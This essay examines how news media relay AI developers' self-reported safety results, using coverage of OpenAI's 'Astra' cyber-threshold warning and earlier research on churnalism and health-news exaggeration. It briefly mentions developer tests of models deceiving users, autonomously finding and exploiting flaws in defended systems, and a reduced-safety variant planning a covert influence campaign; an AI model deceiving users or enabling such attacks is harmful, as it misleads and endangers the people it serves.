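# How news media pass on AI developers' own safety claims, and what would verify them

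## How a company's safety test becomes a news story

AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users. They publish the results themselves. A safety result here means a reported finding about how a model behaves, what harm it could enable, or how well a safeguard works. News organisations often report these results within hours, and readers who don't open the company's document learn only the parts included in the news story.

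Media researchers call news that consists mostly of recycled material "churnalism", and they usually attribute it to reporters having too many stories to write and too little time to check them. That may well apply to AI safety news. But often only the company can run the test, and then more time might not help a reporter check the company's claim.

### From the test to the headline

The company's staff first run a test and decide what the outcome means. The fullest public record is usually the system card, where the developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards, normally on release day. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on biological, chemical and cyber abilities, on AI self-improvement and on safeguards, plus a log of changes.

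The meaning of a safety test result depends on the test conditions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports in its summary that, when acting as an agent, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also helped most often with harmless security tasks and with those useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies in its products. A news story that omits this condition is much more alarming and misleads readers about what customers can get the model to do.

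A blog post typically summarises the system card's main findings. Some reporters get the material early in a briefing under embargo, agreeing not to publish before a set time. Press releases, blog posts, system card summaries and briefings are all announcements, or texts that an organisation issues about itself. News agencies turn announcements into stories, which other outlets reprint or rewrite under their own headlines.

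A case from August 2026 shows most of this path. On Friday 7 August, OpenAI announced a result about Astra, an unreleased model. The next morning, the Indian news agency ANI (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold* that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines this level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in several well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

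"Cannot rule out" means that OpenAI's tests had not shown whether Astra was above or below the line. Some headlines kept that uncertainty. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) uses "may", and Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026) uses "possible". But the headline of iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026) presents an open question as a finding, although the site's one-line summary correctly uses "cannot rule out". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI's Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*, which credits ANI, changed ANI's "significant advances" to "breakthroughs".

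The headlines also differ in framing, the writer's choice of subject and wording. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) focus on OpenAI's decision to pause some internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security requirements. The same announcement could become a story about a dangerous machine, a technical leap or a careful company. All three are fair readings, and all three rest on OpenAI's word. Coverage turned to the release on 1 September, when *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that a broad release was near but that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power.

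Pass-through means repeating an announcement's facts, wording or framing in a news story with little or nothing added. In one small example, the words "Critical-level capability cannot be ruled out at this stage" appear twice in the ANI story, once as a quotation from OpenAI and once, without quotation marks, in the agency's own text.

OpenAI's statement is the best possible evidence that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out a critical ability in Astra. It is much weaker evidence about what Astra could do, because OpenAI built the model, chose the tests, judged the outcome and had a product to sell. A result is unverified until someone independent of the developer has checked it. An unverified result can still be true, and a reporter who writes "OpenAI said" has made no error. The problem arises when the attribution is dropped somewhere between the news agency's report and the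 headline.

### Subsidised news and the word "churnalism"

The American communication scholar Oscar Gandy supplied the economic idea behind most research on this subject. An information subsidy is ready-made material that makes it cheaper for a newsroom to cover what the supplier wants covered. Gandy came to the idea after studying ordinary subsidies in his dissertation on the US Defense Department's funding of educational technology. In an interview published by the Annenberg School for Communication (2024), he credits Randall Bartlett, whose work on economics and power he read as a postdoctoral researcher. Bartlett had written of power delivered through information subsidies. Gandy published a paper on subsidised health news in 1980 and the book *Beyond Agenda Setting* in 1982.

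In *Oral History of Oscar H. Gandy, Jr* (Pooley, 2024), Gandy calls the subsidy an economic argument about inequality, in which actors who already have power pay for information to extend that power. He was thinking mainly of their influence on government decisions. On this view, newspapers are a way to reach policymakers. The argument applies fairly well to AI, since OpenAI named governments among the intended audience for its Astra findings.

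Cardiff University researchers Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008) argue in *Four Rumours and an Explanation* that British newspapers kept a fairly stable number of journalists while adding pages, supplements and online editions. Press releases and agency copy filled the extra space, and most stories in their sample relied wholly or mainly on such material. They suggest that reporters no longer have time to check whether a supplied story is true, so their inquiries end with the press release instead of starting there. Nigel Hawkes, then health editor of *The Times*, told them that journalists were now "churning" stories and could not otherwise produce so many.

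A subsidy does not guarantee coverage, though. *Information Subsidy and Agenda-Building in Local Television News* tracked the material that reached one Indianapolis television station over four weeks in 1987. Producers and assignment editors discarded more than three-quarters of it at the first screening, and they kept material from government and business least often. The supplier does not fully control the resulting coverage either. As a postdoctoral researcher, Gandy compared how newspapers in different cities had headlined the same story about doctors responsible for patients' deaths. He recalls that papers ran softer headlines in cities where households spent more of their budgets on medicine.

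Tony Harcup, who taught journalism at the University of Sheffield, heard the word "churnalism" in a pub after a union meeting and traced it to Waseem Zakir of BBC Scotland. As Harcup (2008) retells it in *Reporters need to ask what they're not being told*, Zakir complained that reporters processed agency copy as it arrived on the wires and perhaps added a local quote. Harcup used the word in a 2004 textbook, but few people noticed. *Churnalism* (Johnston and Forde, 2017) credits the word's later popularity to the Cardiff researchers and to the journalist Nick Davies, whose book *Flat Earth News* appeared in 2008.

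Other writers had made the same pun before Harcup's textbook. In *Churnalism (churn + journalism)*, Popik found it in a 2001 guide for freelancers, where it meant writing fast and fixing the text later. In *The origins of 'Churnalism'*, Monck found it in a 1991 *Boston Globe* column by David Nyhan, who applied it to trashy news that newspapers ran because it sold.

After Davies, the emphasis in discussions of churnalism moved from agency copy to public relations. *Churnalism Exposed* (Moore, 2011) defines churnalism as an article that passes for journalism but is essentially a press release without much added. The usual definition now covers news made mainly by recycling either press releases or news agency copy. Harcup had doubts about combining the two and faulted the Cardiff study for doing so. Agencies, unlike publicists, employ journalists. The distinction blurs with AI announcements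 because the agency story often relays the company's text. Moore notes that publicists prefer to distribute their material through agencies. He also grants that many press releases serve the public interest and that it would be odd for news outlets to ignore them.

### Too little time, or no way in

If lack of time explains how safety results reach the public, comparing news stories with the announcements they are based on should reveal five things.

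1. The stories add little to the announcement: no outside voice, no second document, no question that the company had not already answered.
2. Shortening removes the test conditions and the limits of the result, which an editor can cut without making the story hard to follow. Researchers have looked for the same loss in health news.
3. The issuer's framing survives. If the company presents a result as a sign of its own caution, so do the reporters.
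4. The issuer's errors survive. This is probably the most telling of the five, since separate reporters who each checked the facts would be unlikely to arrive at the same mistake.
5. Nobody returns to the result later, even when new evidence comes in.

Astra fits this explanation only in part. ANI quoted nobody outside OpenAI, as the explanation predicts, but it kept the company's main reservation. The worst distortion, iClarified's use of "Hits", is hard to blame on haste, because "May Hit" would have taken no longer to write. Competition for readers looks like a better explanation there, and it is close to what Nyhan meant by the word in 1991.

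The main rival explanation is that reporters lack the access they need to check the claims. But newsrooms also publish false stories that any reporter could check. Moore's organisation, the Media Standards Trust, helped the film director Chris Atkins plant invented stories in the press, on the condition that they be harmless and fairly easy to disprove. Atkins made up a "chastity garter" that would text a woman's partner when her pulse and skin moisture rose too high. The *Daily Mail* website put it on its front page, and outlets from India to Chicago followed. A few telephone calls would have exposed the hoax, so in this case the newsrooms were at fault.

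A reporter could not have settled by telephone what Astra could do in August 2026, because OpenAI had not released the model. Even after release, the September plan kept its full capabilities from ordinary users. Anthropic also restricts access. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two are one model with different safeguards, and only people and organisations Anthropic has vetted get direct access to Mythos, the more permissive version in biology and cybersecurity. Some tests use versions that differ even more from the product. For one test of Opus 5.5, on planning a covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a "helpful-only variant" with reduced safety training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers unreleased models and has a section on what the company redacts.

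Extra time does not help a reporter check results like these alone. An outside evaluator could help. This is a person or body not employed by the developer that tests its models or examines its claims. For example, Anthropic reports that the research organisation METR tested Mythos 5.1 and reached findings consistent with the company's own view that the model poses a low risk of automating AI research. Because this statement appears in Anthropic's document, it is a primary source for Anthropic's account of METR's work, and a careful reporter would also want METR's own text.

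Lack of access to a model can explain why a news story contains no independent test, but not why it omits a caveat the company itself published. Nor does it explain why a story includes no outside comment, since a reporter can call a security researcher about a model that neither of them can use. Missing caveats, copied errors and missing attributions are therefore evidence of a hurried or careless newsroom. If a story attributes the result, gives the test conditions and quotes a sceptical outsider, but still contains no independent test, that suggests lack of access was the reason.

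Two comparisons would help show whether reporters leave safety claims untested because they lack access to the models or because of how newsrooms work. The first is between claims about models that anyone with an account can try and claims about unreleased models. If reporters leave both untested equally often, lack of access is not what stops them. The second is between coverage before and after outsiders gain access to a model and publish a check of the claim. If reporters then revise the story, access was the obstacle. If hardly anyone reports the check, the obstacle was the newsrooms. Both explanations can be true of a single article.

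### Five questions for a news story

The coverage check is a set of five questions about how reporters handled an announcement. The same questions are used in every case and applied to a handful of early stories. The result for the ANI story is mixed.

| Question | ANI's story on Astra |
| --- | --- |
| Does the reporter quote anyone independent? | No. ANI mentions assessments by "experts" without naming them or their employer. |
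| Does the reporter make clear that the result is the company's own? | Yes, throughout. |
| Does the reporter give the test conditions? | Hardly. ANI explains the threshold and dates the tests to the previous few days, but gives no tasks, scores or number of attempts. |
| Does the reporter give the main limitation stated in the source? | Yes. ANI calls the evaluations preliminary and keeps "cannot be ruled out". |
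| Did anyone correct the story or follow it up? | ANI's page carries no correction. Fried returned to Astra on 1 September, when the news was OpenAI's release plan. |

On the third question, a story may lack the test conditions because the reporter cut them or because the company never published them, and only the company's document can show which. The fifth question is fair to ask only some weeks after the story is published.

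A handful of stories can illustrate how reporters treated a result and show that a given failure happened at least once, but not how often such failures occur. The first stories a search returns are not a random sample, and agency copy inflates the count. For example, the NewKerala site and the Free Press Journal both published ANI's work on Astra under different headlines, so what looks like two newsrooms making the same choice is largely one. Measuring the share of stories that dropped a caveat would require collecting all the coverage of an announcement, or a proper sample of it, and merging such duplicates before counting.

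## How much news comes from press releases: British newspapers and AI coverage

To find out how often British newsrooms rely on announcements, Lewis, Williams and colleagues at Cardiff University traced news stories from two weeks in 2006, one in late March and one in late April, to their sources. Their study, *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, covered all 2,207 domestic news stories published in those weeks by the *Guardian*, *Independent*, *Times*, *Daily Telegraph* and *Daily Mail*. It also covered 402 items from the BBC and ITV evening news and two BBC radio programmes, *Today* and *The World at One*. The team chose respected outlets because they expected to find the least recycled material there.

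### Tracing a story to its source

For each story, the researchers looked for a matching press release, agency report or earlier story in another outlet, then judged how much of the story that material accounted for. Bylines were a poor guide to where a story came from. Newspapers put a named journalist on 72% of their stories and credited only about 1% to an agency, but 30% repeated agency copy almost directly.

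The journalist Nick Davies had raised the money for the study and used its results in *Flat Earth News*. In *Churnalism has taken the place of what we should be doing*, he adds that the *Guardian* newsdesk helped the team collect the material that had reached reporters in those two weeks. If a story's origin was still unclear, the team interviewed reporters and worked backwards to find it.

These are the results for newspapers, as percentages of the 2,207 stories. The columns overlap because an agency story may repeat a press release.

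| How much of the story came from the material | Public relations material | Agency copy and other media | Either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 10 | 30 | 38 |
| Most | 9 | 19 | 22 |
| Part of a mix | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| A little | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| None found | 46 | 30 | 12 |
| Unclear | 13 | – | 8 |

About one newspaper story in five came wholly or mainly from public relations material. One, a *Daily Mail* story about a hay fever vaccine, reproduced a press release from the drug company Cytos and added nothing. Including news agency copy, 60% of stories relied wholly or mainly on pre-packaged material, and only 12% were independent of it.

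The public relations figure is probably too low, because the researchers generally counted only what they could find, and some publicity work leaves almost nothing to trace. The publicist Mark Borkowski told them how his firm had promoted the television presenter Noel Edmonds without an ordinary press release, by arranging interviews with a few chosen outlets and giving short quotable lines to personal contacts.

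The agency figure could be too high, because a reporter and an agency might have taken the same facts and quotations from the same source. Lewis and colleagues thought this unlikely, since most journalists read the agency copy on a subject before they write about it. Harcup also objects that agencies employ journalists who do their own reporting. But some publicity clearly reached newspapers through agencies. Of the 259 stories that seemed to come entirely from public relations material, 47% closely matched agency copy.

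Health coverage relied most on public relations material, with 37% of stories based wholly or mainly on it. Businesses produced 38% of the publicity that reached the newspapers, and charities and pressure groups produced 11%. Broadcasters relied less than newspapers on pre-packaged material of either kind, with 34% of their items based wholly or mainly on it.

Broadcasters also gave thorough context or verification more often, in 42% of items with a single main source, compared with 19% for newspapers. When the finance company Easymoney publicised research claiming that young people were becoming more impatient, newspapers repeated the release fairly uncritically. The *Today* programme put a psychologist on air with the company's owner. Without needing the company's data, the psychologist criticised both the findings and the use of hurried research for publicity.

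### An error and an unread article

The Cardiff team also traced three announcements from press release to newspaper article, and two of them bear on whether time pressure or lack of access explains the result.

In April 2006 a parliamentary committee reported that the government had again overpaid about £2.2 billion in tax credits. The Press Association, Britain's main domestic news agency, gave the wrong year for a separate figure of £15.8 billion. The *Daily Express* printed the same mistake the next day, which is strong evidence of copying. The *Guardian* started from the same releases but wrote about the poor compensation the government had obtained from its software supplier.

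The other case began with a release from the *British Medical Journal* about a review of 89 studies. The review had found no clear health benefit from the omega 3 fats in oily fish. The journal's releases linked to an abstract and to early access to the full article. Eight newspapers ran the story, but only Nigel Hawkes of *The Times*, who also complained about "churning" stories, cited the article. An unnamed *Daily Mail* reporter closely followed an agency story that was a lightly reworded version of the release.

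Lack of access can't explain this, since the other reporters could have read the article. The AI equivalent is the system card, which reporters can read without access to the model.

### Where the 80% comes from

People often cite the Cardiff study as finding that 80% of news is recycled. Davies wrote, more carefully, that 80% of the stories were "wholly, mainly or partially" second-hand. That figure adds the first four entries in the last column of the table (38, 22, 13 and 7). The final 7% covers stories in which reporters had gathered most of the material themselves.

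The 80% therefore includes some decent journalism. For a *Daily Mail* front page about the Food Standards Agency weakening its advice on salt, the reporter took the basic facts from the Press Association and built a critical story with research and opinion from health campaigners. Thep​hrase "80% recycled" gives readers the wrong impression of stories like this, and the 60% figure is a much better measure of dependence.

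Retellings soon dropped the qualifying words. IPRA's *News of Fiction and Pseudo Events*, a page on a public relations association's site, puts the share of stories that come "either wholly or mainly" from ready-made material at 80%, when the correct figure is 60%. *Flat Earth News*, the London Review of Books' review of the book, separates the two figures correctly.

Davies himself stretched two other results. He reported "clear signs of PR input" in 54% of the stories, but the researchers had verified this in only 41%. The other 13% looked like publicity, but the researchers had found no release for them. He also concluded that newspapers properly check only about 12% of their facts. That percentage comes from 112 stories built on a specific factual claim, about 5% of the sample, and the researchers could count only the checks that were visible in print. If a reporter confirmed a figure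 by telephone and the story didn't mention the call, they would have missed it.

### More pages, roughly the same staff

Lewis and colleagues measured newspapers in sample weeks from 1985 to 2006, converting everything to broadsheet pages and subtracting the advertisements. The average daily paper grew from 14.6 editorial pages to 41, while editorial staff numbers stayed fairly flat. They therefore claimed that each journalist had to produce about three times as much as 20 years earlier, and they did not blame individual reporters. Davies went further, saying that the time for finding and checking a story had fallen to a third.

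The growth in pages is better established than the staffing figures. Companies did not report editorial staff every year, some of the staff growth came from buying other titles, and freelancers are not counted. Much of the extra space was in supplements, and filling a page of features is different work from checking a news story. The researchers' averages also suggest that most of the increase in pages per editorial employee came before 1995. Between 1995 and 2004, editorial pages rose by 48% and editorial staff by 39%, although part of that staff growth went into websites and acquired titles.

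The bigger difficulty is that the team traced stories only in 2006. Without a similar count from 1985, nobody can say whether reliance on press releases grew as newspapers added pages. The evidence that it did comes from journalists' memories. Of 42 journalists who answered the team's questions, 30 thought reporters now wrote more stories than a decade earlier, and 38 thought public relations played a greater role. Two-thirds said reporters made fewer checks. Alan Jones, a Press Association correspondent, had gone from writing at most three stories a day to about ten, and usually spent no more than an hour on each.

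These answers fit the workload explanation well. But 34 of the 42 also said that journalists checked public relations material always or more often than not, which is hard to reconcile with how little checking was evident in print. One of the seven who said "rarely" gave a reason other than lack of time. This journalist tried to check factual claims in releases but saw no way to do so when a company had sponsored its own research: "You can't, but you use it anyway." A reporter covering an AI developer's safety result is in a similar position.

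### Later counts

Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008) predicted in *A compromised Fourth Estate?*, an academic article on the same data, that reliance on what Gandy called "information subsidies" would continue and might increase. Two later counts offer some evidence, and neither showed an increase.

In *Detecting Textual Reuse in News Stories, At Scale*, Nicholls (2019) automated the comparison of news articles with agency stories and press releases. He collected about 160,000 articles that leading American and British outlets published online in one month of 2017, along with about 125,000 agency stories and nearly 25,000 press releases from PR Newswire, a company that distributes them. His program split every text into overlapping seven-word sequences and looked up where each had appeared before. It treated an article as original if less than 5% of its text overlapped with earlier material,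 because stock phrases such as "in the early hours of the morning" are common.

On this measure, 70.1% of the text was original, 27.3% came from news agencies and only 0.05% came from the press releases. Nicholls trusted the agency figure but warned that the method could miss a lot of publicity. His figures are shares of text, while the Cardiff figures are shares of stories, so the two can't be compared directly.

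The program misses some copying from press releases for three reasons. PR Newswire carries only some releases, and many publicists now email individual journalists instead. The program also misses lightly rewritten text, because changing one word in every seven leaves nothing to match. And when a release is missing from the database, the program treats the first outlet to copy it as the original author.

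The choice of releases probably matters most. Nicholls points to a Dutch study by Boumans, who collected releases directly from companies and campaign groups and examined newspaper articles that mentioned those organisations. About one in ten of the articles originated from a release. Boumans's study is a more useful comparison for AI because a few companies put out most of the important announcements.

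In *Churnalism 2022*, Ponsford and Davis (2022) made a quicker count for the trade publication Press Gazette. They took the first 100 stories that each of Britain's six most popular commercial news websites published on the morning of 21 June 2022, and judged whether each showed some original journalism. As far as they could tell, public relations and agencies had if anything less influence than in 2008, though they had expected churnalism to have spread. Press releases seemed to account for five of the *Guardian*'s 100 stories, six of *The Sun*'s, seven of *The Mirror*'s and ten of the *Manchester Evening News*'s.

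Much of the recycled material now came from sources other than press releases. *The Sun* had taken 14 stories from Instagram, 13 from television programmes and eight from TikTok.

This is weak evidence of a decline. Ponsford and Davis compared popular websites with mostly upmarket newspapers and used the loose 80% as their baseline. They also judged largely by appearance, without the incoming material that the Cardiff team had. They called the exercise a snapshot and some of their judgments arbitrary. *The Sun* objected that it publishes most of its original work in the afternoon and evening. Still, the count gives some reason to doubt that dependence on press releases has grown steadily.

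### A release with the hiring notice left in

Press releases can appear on news sites without a reporter's involvement. On 23 July 2025 the public relations software company Muck Rack (2025) sent out a release about its own research through the distributor GlobeNewswire. The full text appeared in the business section of the website of a local newspaper, the *Mammoth Times*. The page still has the distributor's name in the opening line, the company's description of its study as "groundbreaking", two paragraphs advertising the company and its product, the words "We're Hiring!" and the email address of the vice president of communications. Share prices from an outside data supplier appear below the release.

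An editor would have removed all that, so the page is almost certainly an automatic feed. It is debatable whether this counts as churnalism. *Copy, paste, and publish*, a systematic review by Brück, Knorr and Guenther (2025), treats churnalism as something journalists do, and this page may not have involved a journalist.

Pages like this can still inflate a count of news stories, as reprinted agency copy does, because a search may return the announcement under a newspaper's name. Readers who arrive from a search engine may also assume that the newspaper has examined the claim.

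### Who gets quoted about AI

Research on AI news has mostly counted subjects and sources. The best-known British study is *An Industry-Led Debate*, from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University. Brennen, Nielsen and their colleagues analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream outlets in 2018. They found that the coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims about AI's value and capabilities. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on industry products, announcements and initiatives. The products included running shoes, since "AI" was a broad label at the time.

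The study's other well-known figure, 33%, has been reported in two ways. According to the Reuters Institute's news release about the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, a third of *articles* were based on industry sources. In later publications, the Institute's researchers give 33% as the share of *unique sources* who came from industry, against 17% from universities. These are different claims, since one article can quote several people. The second is probably right, because it matches the release's statement that industry sources were nearly twice as common as academic ones. A reporter who relied on the release alone could not have noticed the discrepancy.

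Quoting more academics may not be a sufficient remedy, because the academics who appear in the news often have industry ties. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* identified the 150 most-cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States, then counted how often 114 news outlets had mentioned each of them up to September 2019. Only 16% of these scholars had an industry affiliation, but they received 64.8% of the mentions. Their share of academic citations was 18.3%, so scholarly standing does not explain the gap. In each country, ten people accounted for at least 70% of the mentions, and more than half of the scholars had none.

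The Reuters Institute researchers could not tell whether company publicity brings these scholars to reporters' attention or companies hire scholars who are already famous. Some of the British technology journalists they interviewed firmly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did it regularly. Some also admitted reusing quotations from releases or from other outlets' articles, which helps explain why the same names keep coming up.

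This makes the first question of the coverage check harder to answer. A professor who comments on a developer's safety test may also work for that developer or a rival. "Independent" has to mean independent of the company in question, which a university title does not prove.

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, studied a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called industry staff "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". It tended to present people from outside the industry as sceptics, whatever they had said.

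Barakat does not give the number of articles in the sample, which covers one newspaper over three months. A high share of industry voices is also partly unavoidable, because a story about a company's product ought to quote the company. None of these studies reports how many stories about a company's claim quote only that company, which would be a more informative figure.

In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute says that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, says that follow-up is missing, and that reporters have moved on to the next release by the time anyone could find out whether a product worked. She blames speed and an industry that rewards novelty, which is the workload explanation again.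 These are informed opinions rather than measurements, but Porto's could be tested fairly easily by checking whether old announcements led to a second story.

### Gloomy stories can also come from the company

Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, reports that computer scientists and technologists privately complain of relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots". He thinks the research mostly suggests the opposite. A review of 30 studies found that coverage was largely positive and took an economic angle, and a Canadian team found that technology news was optimistic and included few critical voices. Most of this research predates the chatbot boom.

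*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) gives the complaint some support. It covers 8,924 articles about AI published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Piper and Pearman used two language models to state each article's moral and label its tone. North American articles stood out for words such as "skepticism", "risk" and "greed", and were about 15 percentage points more likely than the others to carry a cautionary moral.

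Most of that gap reflects the general gloom of North American news. After the researchers adjusted for how negative each article was, North American outlets still covered AI more gloomily than outlets elsewhere, but the difference shrank to five points. They also covered AI less gloomily than other subjects, with about 33% of their AI articles negative, against 41% of their other articles.

None of this contradicts the findings on sources, because a frightening story can still rest entirely on a company's word, as the coverage of Astra did. The distinction between tone and sourcing matters more for safety results than for most corporate news. Press officers normally supply good news, so a worried tone might suggest that the reporter has consulted other sources. When the announcement is itself a warning, a reporter who sounds worried may just be repeating the company's framing.

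### What nobody has counted

No published study appears to have measured how much of AI developers' announcements reappears in the news. The Cardiff team measured copying, but long before the AI boom. The studies of AI news count topics, sources and tone, which isn't enough to show whether a story was copied. A story that quotes an industry source on an industry topic could be a copied press release or the result of a month's investigation.

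Measuring how much AI coverage comes from developers' announcements looks quite feasible. AI developers post most of their announcements on their own websites with dates, so they are far easier to trace than Borkowski's private conversations with journalists. A researcher could load those posts and system cards into a program like Nicholls's and look for matching text in the following week's news. The program would miss private briefings and rewritten sentences. It would also miss changes in meaning, such as a dropped test condition or a "may" that had become a "does". To find those changes, someone has to read the announcement and the story side by side, as researchers have already done for exaggeration in health news.

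## What happens to exaggeration and caveats: the health news studies

When a university publicises medical research, its press release summarises a paper that outside scientists have reviewed. Researchers studying health news can therefore compare a claim in the newspaper, the release and the paper to see where it grew stronger.

For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected the 462 press releases that Britain's 20 leading research universities issued in 2011 about published research relevant to human health. They also collected the papers themselves and 668 related stories in the national press. Andy Williams, one of the researchers, had also worked on the Cardiff newspaper study.

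### Paper, release and story

The team looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice more direct than the paper's, causal claims based only on a correlation, and animal or cell research presented as if it were about people. If wine drinkers get more cancer, for example, that correlation could be due to wine or to some other habit they share.

The researchers ranked causal claims on a seven-step scale, where "might increase" is above "linked to" and below "increases". They counted a press release as exaggerated if its title or first two sentences made a claim that ranked higher than any in the paper's abstract or discussion, and they judged news stories the same way.

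| Kind of exaggeration | Share of releases with it | Share of stories with it, after an exaggerated release | Share of stories with it, after other releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell findings applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration in these health stories was already in the press release, although reporters usually get the blame. Press officers normally write a release together with the scientists, who approve it before it goes out, so Sumner and colleagues assign most of the responsibility to the scientists.

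The researchers measured exaggeration against the scientific paper, which may itself be wrong. They were not experts in every field involved, so they did not try to judge whether a stronger claim was scientifically justified. Some papers are probably too cautious, and many already claim too much.

### If every release had been accurate

For causal claims, the sample had 261 relevant stories. Of these, 92 followed exaggerated press releases and 169 followed other releases.

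- 81% of 92 is about 75 exaggerated stories.
- 18% of 169 is about 30 exaggerated stories.

That makes about 105 exaggerated stories out of 261, or 40%. (The published figure is 39%, because the researchers adjusted for several stories coming from one release.) If every release had been accurate and the 18% rate had applied to all 261 stories, about 47 would have been exaggerated, less than half as many.

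This step assumes that the wording of the release caused the difference, and that with accurate releases, reporters would have exaggerated as rarely in those 92 stories as they did in the other 169. They might not have, because some findings are tempting to exaggerate, for reporters as well as press officers. In that case, a more careful release would help less than the calculation suggests.

There is good evidence that reporters at least used the releases. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* (Bossema, Burger and colleagues, 2019) found that 64% of the same British stories repeated a quotation from the release. The releases' wording therefore probably had some effect, though the finding doesn't show how much.

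The 18% also matters because the newsroom introduced the exaggeration in those stories. The headline that changed OpenAI's "cannot rule out" to "Hits" is an example.

### Three more samples

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, repeated the study with 534 releases from leading journals, including *The Lancet*, *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. The journals exaggerated less often than the universities. This is a little surprising because many scientists believe that they restrain press officers, and scientists tend to have less say in a journal's release than in a university's.

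*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) sampled 348 releases from 2014 and 2015 from the same 20 universities. This time two researchers coded every document. The most independent test was a Dutch study, *Overdreven gezondheidsnieuws* ("exaggerated health news"; Schat, Bossema and colleagues, 2018), which examined 129 releases from 2015 and 185 stories.

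The results for causal claims are very consistent:

| Source and year of the releases | Exaggerated releases | Exaggerated stories, after an exaggerated release | Exaggerated stories, after other releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British universities, 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Journals, 2011 | 21% | 80% | 26% |
| British universities, 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Dutch universities, 2015 | 20% | 92% | 6% |

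The finding about animal research also held up in the British replication. Exaggeration appeared in 72% of stories when the press release was exaggerated and in 9% when it was not. The finding about advice did not hold up, as exaggerated advice appeared in 49% of stories when the release exaggerated it and in 60% when the release did not, a difference that chance could explain.

Bratton and colleagues think the definition of exaggeration was at fault. Under the coding rules, if a paper links chocolate to a lower risk of disease and gives no advice, a press officer who adds a sensible warning against eating too much chocolate has exaggerated. Exaggeration is much easier to measure reliably when the research method determines which claims are too strong. For example, a causal claim is too strong if the study is only correlational.

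### Does exaggeration get more coverage?

Sumner and colleagues found no clear evidence that exaggeration brought universities more coverage. In their 2011 university sample, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others. The gap was also seven points for exaggerated advice and for exaggerated claims based on animal research. None of these gaps was statistically significant.

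The British evidence shows no clear gain in coverage from exaggerating a press release, but it doesn't rule one out. The three British studies made eight comparisons between exaggerated releases and others. Exaggerated releases were slightly more likely to get coverage in seven, though never by more than chance could explain, and clearly less likely in the eighth, which concerned advice in journal releases. In the Dutch sample, exaggerated releases were 1.45 times as likely to get coverage, a barely statistically significant result. Exaggeration probably helps a little or not at all.

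None of these studies could compare two versions of the same release, so the exaggerated releases may have described less interesting studies. Bratton and colleagues describe an experiment that avoids this problem. Trainee journalists judged the newsworthiness of releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and in whether they included a caveat. Neither had a detectable effect on their judgments. The trainees said they chose stories mainly by topic and likely audience size.

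### Caveats survive about half the time

Press officers and scientists often fear that a caveat will put reporters off, or that reporters will cut it. To test this, the 2016 study combined its journal releases with the earlier university releases, for a total of 996. Only 14% of releases about correlational findings warned readers about the causal claim.

Releases with such a caveat did not get less coverage; 63% led to a news story, compared with 47% of those without. For caveats about advice, the figures were 48% and 56%, but only 29 releases had one, and the difference could easily be chance.

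Reporters also used the caveats. When the release had a caveat about cause, 46% of the stories included one, compared with 10% when it did not. For caveats about advice, the figures were 47% and 8.5%.

These numbers partly support the workload explanation, which predicts that caveats disappear as reporters shorten the material. When a release included a caveat, more than half of the stories left it out. But most releases had no caveat to cut, so newsrooms are not solely responsible for the missing caveats.

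Sumner and colleagues caution that press releases with caveats may have had other features that attracted coverage, which would hide any loss of coverage the caveats caused. They add that reporters may notice caveats partly because they are rare, and so might ignore them more often if every release had one.

### A randomised trial

Only an experiment could show whether changing a press release changes the news. Adams, Challenger and colleagues ran one in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019). Nine British press offices sent them health releases shortly before publication. The researchers randomly assigned 312 releases to four groups and collected 2,257 news stories about them.

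For one group of press releases, the researchers suggested wording for the headline and main claim that matched the evidence, such as "may" for a correlation. For a second group, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions. For the control group, they suggested a trivial change, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink". Press offices could refuse the suggestions.

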